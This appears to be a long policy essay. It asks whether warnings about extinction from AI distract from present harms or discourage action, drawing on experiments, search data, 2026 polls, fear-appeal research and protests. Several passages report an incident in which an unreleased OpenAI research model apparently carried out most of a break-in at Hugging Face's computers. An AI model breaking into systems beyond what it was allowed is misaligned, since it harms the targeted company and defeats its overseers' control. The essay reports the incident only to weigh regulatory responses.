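Shorter forecasts make the two risks look more alike, but they may also make people compete harder over which to deal with first. Lifland and colleagues think it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the development of frontier AI. An official who believes them, and who can get only one bill through parliament before 2028, has a strong reason to put off regulating hiring software. An official who thinks the forecast is wrong will see the same distraction that Crawford complained of in 2016.

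### Measures that serve both concerns

**Incident reporting** would require companies to tell a public authority when their systems cause harm or escape control. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that executives elsewhere in the AI industry demanded more details from OpenAI. OpenAI decided when to provide them, whereas a legal duty would not depend on a company's goodwill. The hard part is deciding what counts as an incident. A rule that covered only serious damage would miss the warning signs in May. A rule limited to released products would miss the unreleased research model that carried out most of the break-in, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may have this gap. Even a rule that covered both could leave out a benefits program that wrongly cuts off thousands of people.

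Independent testing serves both concerns if the testers look for both kinds of problem. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models after the break-in. Their access would have been just as useful to someone checking whether the models give worse medical advice to some groups of patients, but that is a separate test and needs different experts. A law that requires only "independent testing" is the kind of vague agreement that Stix and Maas warned about.

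**Liability** makes companies pay for the damage they do. It works best when the victim knows who caused the harm. Hugging Face could sue over the break-in, but a job applicant often can't sue because nobody tells them that software rejected them. Public officials can sometimes investigate when victims can't. Alabama's attorney general, for example, has sent OpenAI a subpoena over the break-in, according to Axios. Liability is a much weaker tool against extinction because nobody would be left to sue, and even after a smaller catastrophe a company can't pay out more than it is worth. It may still help indirectly if the fear of ordinary lawsuits makes companies more careful in general.

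### Measures that pull the concerns apart

Rules that apply only to the largest models make sense to someone worried about superintelligence, which will presumably need a lot of computing power. But those rules don't cover COMPAS, software that some US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2018 two researchers predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS with a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. A formula that simple would fall below any threshold based on computing power.

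Limits on open release are harder to sort. Once a company has published a model, it can't take it back, and OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its own before long. That worries people who fear loss of control. But Hugging Face used open models to investigate the break-in, and Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the defence came from a Chinese one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". He could be expected to say this, since his company's business is hosting open models, but the investigation is a good example of how such access can help defenders.

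People who care about present harms also disagree among themselves about open models. These models let outside researchers look for bias without a company's permission, but they also let abusers make sexual deepfakes without any company being able to stop them.

Swoboda and colleagues give removing biased or abusive material from training data as an example of a conflict between addressing present and long-run risks. The conflict may be less severe than it looks, because a team can use much the same tools to remove instructions for making pathogens. But the work can harm the people who do it. In 2021 and 2022, workers in Nairobi reviewed violent text and images for a subcontractor so that ChatGPT would produce less violent content. They earned less than $2 an hour, and some said the work had done them lasting psychological damage.

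### Whose losses count

The two camps could reach an agreement that overlooks the workers in Nairobi. For example, a researcher who fears extinction and one who studies bias could both support cleaner training data without considering the people who clean it.

Arthur Gwagwa and Warmhold Mollema, philosophers at Utrecht University, make a broader version of this objection on behalf of the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024), they argue that what people regard as the "worst case" depends on their culture and their idea of intelligence. For some it is a machine that turns the world into paperclips, and for others it is a few foreign companies controlling the information everybody else relies on. If rich countries write the rules, those rules will protect against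 the outcomes that rich countries fear.

They describe two injustices that could result. The first, which they call cultural imposition, is that countries with little power might have to accept laws designed for somewhere else. The second is that people might suffer harms the authorities don't recognise, because nobody with influence has had the same experience or has a word for it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker named this "hermeneutical injustice". Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, for example, women who suffered it had trouble explaining to an employer what was wrong.

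Gwagwa and Mollema still want a global agreement because they think powerful states and companies will otherwise do as they like. They want countries to agree first on which benefits and harms matter, with the Global South's experience fully recognised, and then on common standards and ways of coordinating. Stix and Maas's method, by contrast, leaves the deeper questions for later. It is unclear whether the United Nations, where Gwagwa and Mollema would hold the discussion, could do what they ask. Governments speak there, and a government may have no more interest in its country's underpaid data workers than a foreign company does.

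Power can also divide people within one country who want similar laws. In the United States, a network of political funds called Public First spends money on elections to support AI safety. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* quotes Zachary Jones, who complained that Public First had repeatedly backed moderate Democrats against progressives who also wanted comprehensive AI regulation. Jones thought this was turning the left against people who work on AI safety. He is one critic, and the funds may have had other reasons for their choices, but a progressive who lost an election this way would probably not be persuaded by a call for unity.

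Bringing more people into the negotiations would answer part of the objection, but it would also slow the talks down. Anyone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 would find that delay hard to accept.

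## Does worry about extinction reduce worry about present harms?

If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who hear a lot about extinction should care less about biased decisions, deepfakes and lost jobs. Researchers have looked for this effect in experiments and search records, and polls give some further evidence. It matters whether "caring" means worry or attention, because someone can worry about many things at once but can read only one article at a time.

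### How much attention would have to grow

Suppose people spend 100 hours reading about AI, 10 of them on extinction and 90 on present harms. A prominent researcher then resigns with a warning, and extinction's share rises to 40%. If people still spend 100 hours on AI, present harms drop from 90 hours to 60. But if the resignation gets people to spend 150 hours on AI, present harms keep all 90 of theirs:

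150 × 60% = 90

With a total of 120 hours, present harms would get 72, and with 200 they would get 120. In general, present harms lose no attention as long as total attention to AI grows by at least as much as attention to extinction. When the total rises from 100 to 150 hours, extinction also gains 50 hours (from 10 to 60), so present harms still get 90.

Neither a smaller share for present harms nor a steady number of hours therefore settles whether the extinction debate distracted people. People were bound to read more about AI of every kind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If time spent on present harms stayed at 90 hours but would have risen to 110 without the extinction debate, the debate reduced it by 20 hours. Nobody can observe those 110 hours, so the best evidence comes from experiments that show extinction warnings to some people and not to others.

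### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered the experiments, putting their hypotheses and planned analyses on record in advance so that they could not pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

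They started with real news headlines and opening lines, and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same style. One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, a second read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated statements about what AI might do, on up to three measures:

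- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants and measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely a problem was with how much it would matter. In Study 2, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood and impact separately. Study 3, in June, used all three measures with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

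The extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
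| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | -0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and about three would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect. They adjusted the P values upwards to allow for this.

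Six of the seven effects are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, but only the first is clearly not due to chance. In Study 1, people who had just read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than people who had read nothing did, as we would expect if the two worries rise together. The effect was smaller in Study 3 and could have been due to chance.

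The exception is Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, perhaps because a biased hiring program seems minor compared with human extinction. The adjusted P value of 0.051 only just misses the usual cut-off, which is not a good reason to dismiss the result. Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt, because the effect there was +0.11. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a plausible range of about -0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as 0.42.

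Either of two differences between the studies might explain why their results disagree. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Participants in Study 2 also rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, so if extinction headlines do make present harms seem less important, the effect is probably small.

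The impact ratings were the only measure that showed any hint of distraction, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms were more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Since extinction would obviously be worse than any deepfake, people may have found it too hard to imagine, or may have given a high score to anything serious.

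Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people are "much more worried about present risks" than about future catastrophes. The capability and likelihood ratings support this, but it doesn't answer the distraction hypothesis, because present harms could be people's main worry and still worry them less than before.

### What the experiments leave out

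The experiments measured the effect of reading five more headlines, which is a small amount of exposure. By 2024, participants in every group, including the control group, had already had a year to hear about extinction from the 2023 letters and the news coverage that followed. If the debate had already drawn people's worry away from bias, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

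Participants could also give every statement the highest score. This makes the ratings a reasonable measure of worry but a poor measure of attention, since nobody had to choose between reading about extinction and reading about deepfakes. The ratings also measure opinions, so they don't show whether worried people act. Hoes and Gilardi did measure whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI development and whether they supported AI regulation, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the three ratings.

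Finally, the participants were members of the public who take surveys online, and many critics are more concerned about legislators and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but calls the effect on institutions an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. In the University of Zurich article, Hoes claims only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones. That claim is more modest than her paper's title and fits the evidence better.

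### Worry and attention during the pandemic

Psychologists studying climate change had already considered the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people can worry about only so much, so a new worry displaces an old one. Covid-19 was a severe test of this hypothesis because almost everyone acquired the same large new worry within a few weeks.

Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020. In a 2021 paper, they reported little sign that concern had fallen. Participants even considered climate change a bigger threat than Covid-19. Since the same people answered both times, a change in who took the survey can't explain the result.

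In 2023 Matthew Sisco and colleagues, including Elke Weber, the psychologist most associated with the hypothesis, distinguished worry from attention. They found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. People who became more worried about one threat tended, if anything, to be more worried about the other.

If AI works the same way, both sides could be partly right. News coverage of extinction could displace coverage of deepfakes, as Richards and colleagues feared when they wrote about limited attention, while the public stayed as worried about deepfakes as before. Pollsters would then find no distraction, but campaigners would find it harder to get deepfake victims' stories on the news.

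The comparison with Covid-19 and climate change is inexact because extinction and present harms from AI are often discussed together, as they were in the pause letter, while an article about a Covid ward had little reason to mention the climate. The two AI risks therefore have more opportunity to share attention, but they may also compete more directly for the time of the same technology reporters.

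### What people searched for in 2023

Erich Grunewald's 2023 analysis, which Swoboda and colleagues relied on, measured attention rather than worry. He used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to check whether people lost interest in present harms when extinction was in the news in the spring of 2023. Grunewald works on AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people concerned about existential risk than to those concerned about present harms.

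Searches for most terms related to AI's present harms didn't fall after extinction made the news. Compared with the months between ChatGPT's release and that news, searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher, though searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" were lower. But people were becoming more interested in AI generally, so the increases might have been larger without the talk of extinction.

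Grunewald therefore tried to estimate the effect of that talk. He assumed that general interest in AI drives searches about both extinction and present harms. Holding that interest constant, he asked whether searches for a topic such as algorithmic bias were higher or lower than expected when searches about extinction were high. His results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much a topic's search numbers normally vary. An increase of 0.3 standard deviations would make an average week for a topic busier than about 62% of weeks.

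When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, the organisation Joy Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, slightly more than chance would easily explain, while searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.2, which chance could easily explain. The two terms cover nearly the same subject, so the opposite signs suggest that the method picked up a lot of noise.

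The strongest evidence of distraction in the data comes from searches for copyright. These rose considerably over the period, but Grunewald estimates that they would have risen further if people had been less interested in extinction. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss that loss. However, people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

The estimates also depend on strong assumptions. One is that nothing except general interest in AI affected both searches about extinction and searches about present harms. A Senate hearing that covered both topics would break this assumption and make it look as if interest in one increased interest in the other. Another is that general interest in AI affects interest in extinction but not the other way round. If warnings of extinction got people interested in AI for the first time, and some of them went on to read about bias, the method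 would miss that benefit because it holds general interest constant. These two errors would bias the estimates in opposite directions, and we can't tell which is larger. Grunewald himself called this evidence weak.

He also found that several of the critics became better known. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for Emily Bender, one of the critics who replied to the pause letter, rose by 0.4. People who focus on present harms also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the burst of news about extinction than before it. A journalist covering a warning about extinction needs someone who disagrees, and that person can use the interview to talk about bias. But a critic who spends the interview arguing about extinction has less time to discuss bias, so more interest in Bender does not necessarily mean more attention to the harms she writes about.

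Grunewald came to think the question unimportant, reasoning that people who agreed on the size of each risk would stop arguing over which one was the distraction. That seems too optimistic, because two editors could agree on the size of both risks and still disagree about whether a front-page story on extinction makes readers more or less likely to read one about benefits software.

Counting news stories by the type of AI risk they cover would test attention more directly than searches can. The results would have to include the number of stories of each type as well as its share of the total. In the example of the 100 hours, present harms fall from 90% of the total to 60% but still get the same number of hours, so a researcher who published only percentages would wrongly report distraction. Hoes and Gilardi cite an analysis of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often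 takes up existential themes, but this doesn't establish whether editors dropped other stories to make room for the alarmist ones.

### The polls of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September and the argument that followed exposed far more people to warnings of extinction than any experiment could. In a four-day poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development (Reuters 2026, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*). If talk of extinction strongly reduced worry about present harms, polls should show that worry falling.

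The closest we have to a before-and-after measure is a poll question about AI's effect on daily life. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found in March that 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac's second survey, released under the same title on 30 September, found 53%. The March poll alone had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, so we can conclude almost nothing from a two-point change. In the September poll, 73% of people were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but we can't tell how much of that concern was new because we have no earlier answers to the same question.

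In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the polls began asking in March. The distraction hypothesis predicts the opposite, but the September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points. If the August poll was about the same size, a difference of less than four points could plausibly be due to chance.

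Other polls that month found people worried about both kinds of danger:

- On 13–15 September, the London polling company Public First (not the American political network of the same name) surveyed 2,064 people for Politico. It found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, and 17% called this "almost certain", according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).
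- Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and they were also concerned about losing jobs to AI, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).
- About eight in ten wanted the government to make a priority of protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to prioritise keeping AI under human control, as Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported from a survey of 2,140 adults.

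The last of these results shows that the two concerns can coexist, but not which one people would sacrifice, because people can easily call both a priority when they don't have to give anything up. In September, after three weeks of warnings about machines out of control, Quinnipiac asked people to choose. It found that 52% were still more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. This is not quite a choice between present harms and extinction, since a terrorist who used AI to make a virus would fall under the first concern and could kill a very large number of people.

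### Why the polls cannot show cause

Someone who believes that talk of extinction distracts from present harms could reply that worry about everyday harm should have kept rising, and that this talk may have stopped it. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period. If the first share had kept rising at the same pace, it would have reached about 61% by September, eight points above the actual figure.

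A trend based on two polls is weak evidence for that conclusion, and other pollsters disagree about whether there was a trend at all. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. In the same survey, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. But Pew Research Center (2026) found hardly any change. In June 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a year later 52% were. Pew lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited, and more than a third do, which may hide changes that other pollsters detect.

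In Pew's earlier polls, the proportion of respondents more concerned than excited about AI did rise, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out in those months, but millions of people also used ChatGPT for the first time, and teachers first had to deal with essays it had written. The polls can't separate the effect of the letter and statement from the effect of ChatGPT, so the rise isn't clear evidence that fear of extinction increases other worries.

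The same problem arises in September 2026. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's computers, and midterm candidates were arguing about data centres. Either of these, or something that happened at work, could have changed people's views of AI in daily life.

Party differences are also inconclusive. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI in general very serious. So the group that worried more about extinction also worried more about AI overall. One worry may increase the other, or Democrats may have worried more about both because they trusted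 neither the AI companies nor a president who had dismissed the warnings.

Comparing people who followed the September news with people who missed it may not get around these problems, because the two groups probably differed beforehand. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. People who knew more were presumably also more likely to read about Coxon's resignation, so any gap in concern between readers and non-readers in September could have existed before he resigned.

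## Does fear of extinction lead people to act or to give up?

Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone could join a march or stop reading the news, and either way would tell a pollster they were worried. Polls therefore can't test the futility claim, which is about what people do once they are worried. Psychologists have studied that question since the 1950s, mostly with health warnings.

### When frightening people works

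In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach reported an experiment in which American high-school students heard lectures on dental hygiene. The students who heard the most alarming lecture changed their habits least. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach described three ways people defend themselves against a message that makes them anxious. They stop paying attention, become hostile to whoever is giving the message, or avoid the subject by forgetting it or deciding the threat is small.

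A widely used theory, the extended parallel process model, explains why the same warning can lead to either action or avoidance. People first judge how serious a threat is and whether it could affect them, and they ignore it if it seems trivial or remote. If it frightens them, they consider whether they can do anything about it. Those who think they can will try to control the danger, while the others try to control their fear, for example by rejecting the message, as *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* explains.

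Psychologists call the belief that you can do something about a threat "efficacy". Its two parts are believing that a remedy works and believing that you can carry it out. A smoker may be sure that quitting prevents cancer but doubt that she can quit. With extinction from AI, people usually doubt the remedy, since almost anyone can email a legislator but few expect one email to make a difference.

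*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people. In each experiment, some people received a frightening message and others received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who received one was more persuaded than about 61% of the people in the comparison groups.

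The effect was 0.43 when the message also assured people that they could do something useful. Without that assurance, the message still worked, but the effect was only 0.21. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired. This counts against the strongest form of the futility claim, that people who hear about a danger but not a remedy do less than if they had heard nothing.

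Janis and Feshbach's result also did not hold up as a general rule. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones. If the same is true of AI, campaigners would do about as well warning of extinction as warning of a large cyberattack.

The comparison between 0.43 and 0.21 is weak because experiments that included an assurance may have differed from the rest in other ways. Comparing people within one experiment is more reliable, but those results conflict. In an antismoking study, frightening messages raised people's intention to quit by 0.81 standard deviations when paired with an efficacy message and had no effect without one. In a study of women and exercise, fear had its largest effect on the women who received no efficacy message, though each comparison involved only 40 women.

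Tannenbaum and colleagues also counted a change of attitude as a success. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Just six qualified, and in those, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) also found that behaviour changed most when strong fear came with a strong efficacy message.

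Few researchers measure whether frightening messages change behaviour, even when the behaviour would be easy to count. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, and in only one had the researchers checked whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a frightening message made no difference. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours using fear, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks it doesn't work, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*.

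Most of these experiments were about people protecting themselves. A smoker who quits gets most of the benefit, whereas someone who marches against superintelligence shares any benefit with eight billion others. The closest comparison in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data is 13 samples on environmental and social issues. The average effect in those samples was 0.24, but the plausible range ran from almost nothing (0.02) to 0.45.

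The warnings of September 2026 described an enormous threat but gave the public very little sense of efficacy. Forlini complained that Jacob Coxon had not told people what to do, and this theory predicts that such a gap will matter most. Amodei did propose remedies a few days later, but they were for companies and governments to carry out.

### Sharing a warning and planting a tree

The best evidence on messages of doom comes from research on climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of warming, another was an appeal to work together, and a third asked participants to write a letter for a child to read in the future. The control group read a passage from a literary text.

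Participants then said whether they would share a piece of climate information on social media. They could also do a dull task, searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant completed, up to eight.

The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten methods. But people who read it then earned fewer trees than the control group.

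Sharing is the part of the response to AI warnings that everybody can see, so it can be mistaken for readiness to act. Coxon's post reached an enormous audience, but if AI warnings work like the climate message, a post could spread that widely and still leave its readers slightly less willing to do anything tedious about the problem. This doesn't mean that sharing replaces effort. In every group, including the one that read about doom, people who were willing to share also earned more trees than people who weren't.

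Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the message may have made planting a few trees seem futile against such a large problem. They also suggest that participants may have run out of patience, since the methods that reduced tree planting took the longest to complete. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other methods appeared to increase tree planting, though some of the reductions remained. The appeal to work together and the letter to a child also reduced tree planting, and neither involves telling people that the situation is hopeless, so impatience explains the results at least as well as despair does.

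The doom message also reduced support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. They were a minority, since belief averaged about 86 out of 100. Far fewer people are that sure about extinction from AI, so a similar message about AI might put off a larger share of its audience.

In a linked study, neither academics nor members of the public could accurately predict the effect on tree planting among the American participants. People who say that fear of AI will either paralyse or mobilise the public are making the same kind of prediction.

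### Tests of messages about AI

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

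Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that abstract risks such as extinction fail to mobilise the public. Their method can't show this, because it only ranks messages against one another. Suppose a message about jobs would get 30 people in 100 to sign a petition and a message about extinction would get 25. The extinction message would rank lower even though it had recruited a quarter of its audience. The jobs message could also rank higher if neither recruited anybody. In addition, the participants only predicted what would move them, so the study did not measure whether they would act.

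Three messages per theme is also a small sample. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. People picked the other mental health messages as best about as often as worst. A better-written extinction message might have done better too.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for two organisations concerned with AI's risks and for Blue State, a campaign agency. They take the risk of extinction seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to fail. But the result supports their recommended strategy of campaigning on jobs and children to win safety laws that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

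They think extinction messages do badly partly because people avoid reminders of their own death, though they acknowledge having no direct evidence of this for AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested several predictions of the theory behind this idea in 89 samples where the message mentioned death, and found no support for them. People may have preferred the other messages simply because they found them easier to believe.

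*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of about an hour of argument, whereas the message test compared short texts. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard based on his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event.

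Participants twice estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants gave the same answer both times. Participants chose from wide bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could jump by 20 points when the middle of the group moved up one band.

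People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. The audience was also unusual from the start, because people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction. The median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%.

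The proportion who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. That is slight evidence against despair, since people who think a disaster is unavoidable have little reason to want governments to work on it. But agreeing with a statement takes little effort, and Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone planned to write to Congress, give money or join a campaign. Their study therefore shows that an event can change beliefs, but not whether it changes what people do.

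### Anxiety and life choices

Some people do seem to feel helpless about AI, though not necessarily because they fear extinction. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. It found that 60% of students worried that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI, and 57% felt daunted by the future. People described AI and technological change as things that happened to them.

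This resembles the learned helplessness that O'Sullivan blamed on talk of superintelligence, but these students were worried about finding a job. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs seldom linked political action to the risk to their own work. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. So even the theme that did best in the message test can leave people thinking that politics can't help them.

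Some people who fear extinction may be changing how they live. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Coxon told the BBC that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. This is one man's account of people he knew. Buying rural property would be a way of acting on fear, but at best it would protect only the buyer, and it might mean the buyer had given up on preventing the disaster.

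Other insiders tried to change what the companies were doing. Coxon resigned, and others had signed the July letter from AI companies' employees. A resignation from Anthropic makes the news, so these insiders had influence that most frightened people don't have. Under the psychological theory, people with that influence would be more likely to act.

Researchers could test whether talk of extinction itself causes despair by randomly assigning people to read about it, asking them how much control they think anyone has over AI, and giving them a useful but tedious task. The tree-planting task is a good model because it measures effort instead of opinion.

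### Marches and ballots

Protests against advanced AI have been small. PauseAI (2026), which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced systems, reported that more than 300 people, the equivalent of about one Londoner in 30,000, marched through London on 28 February. It called the march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI.

The warnings in September did not immediately draw large crowds. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) describes campaigners taking Hubinger's estimate to Downing Street. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people attended the rally on 17 September, nine days after Coxon resigned. In mid-October, SmarterArticles concluded that belief had risen "on cue" but behaviour had not.

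That verdict was premature. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that a PauseAI rally in London drew around 1,000 people on 21 November, about three times the turnout in February. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported only "hundreds" of marchers that weekend. One of them told its reporter that he knew his fears sounded like science fiction, but that experts thought superintelligence might be a year or two away. He expected it to be powerful beyond people's wildest dreams, but that didn't stop him from marching. PauseAI's British director had said before September that each protest was bigger than the last, so the warnings may not explain all of the growth.

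A thousand people is still very few when most Americans tell pollsters that they see a moderate or greater risk of AI destroying humanity. But the people who stayed at home have not necessarily despaired. They may think the risk is distant, have other plans, or expect somebody else to go. SmarterArticles also finds it odd that people who expect AI to destroy humanity keep using chatbots, but one person who gives up a chatbot loses something useful and does almost nothing to prevent extinction.

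These protests were also about issues other than extinction. PauseAI organised the February march with Pull the Plug, a group that focuses on existing harms, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that the head of PauseAI Global told the marchers that their concerns included labour, art and democracy as well as safety.

American campaigners built a broader alliance for a walkout on 20 October. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quoted Hubinger's warning that AI could kill all humans, and listed a nurses' union and environmental groups among the organisers' partners. Speakers in Boston planned to raise issues including jobs, democracy and the environment, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026). KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026)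 reported that activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The organisers evidently thought that a warning about extinction would help them recruit people who were also worried about present harms.

On 3 November, two weeks after the walkout, American voters opposed the AI industry in far larger numbers by backing restrictions in nearly all of the local ballot measures on data centres. Opponents of the centres talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

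Trippenbach and colleagues would probably say that people act on harms they can picture in their own lives. A higher electricity bill is easier to picture than a superintelligence. But voting also takes much less time than marching. People who were already at the polls for the midterm elections needed only a few more seconds to vote on a data centre, while a march can take most of a day.

A London march on 5 December allows a rough comparison of these explanations. Extinction Rebellion, an environmental protest group, and Pull the Plug organised it to demand AI regulation and a halt to the expansion of data centres. Mills reports that it drew hundreds of people, no more than PauseAI's rally two weeks earlier. So when both groups had to march, concern about data centres did not draw a bigger crowd than concern about advanced AI. This suggests that the effort of taking part matters, though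 two marches with different organisers can't settle the question, and few people in central London live beside a data centre.

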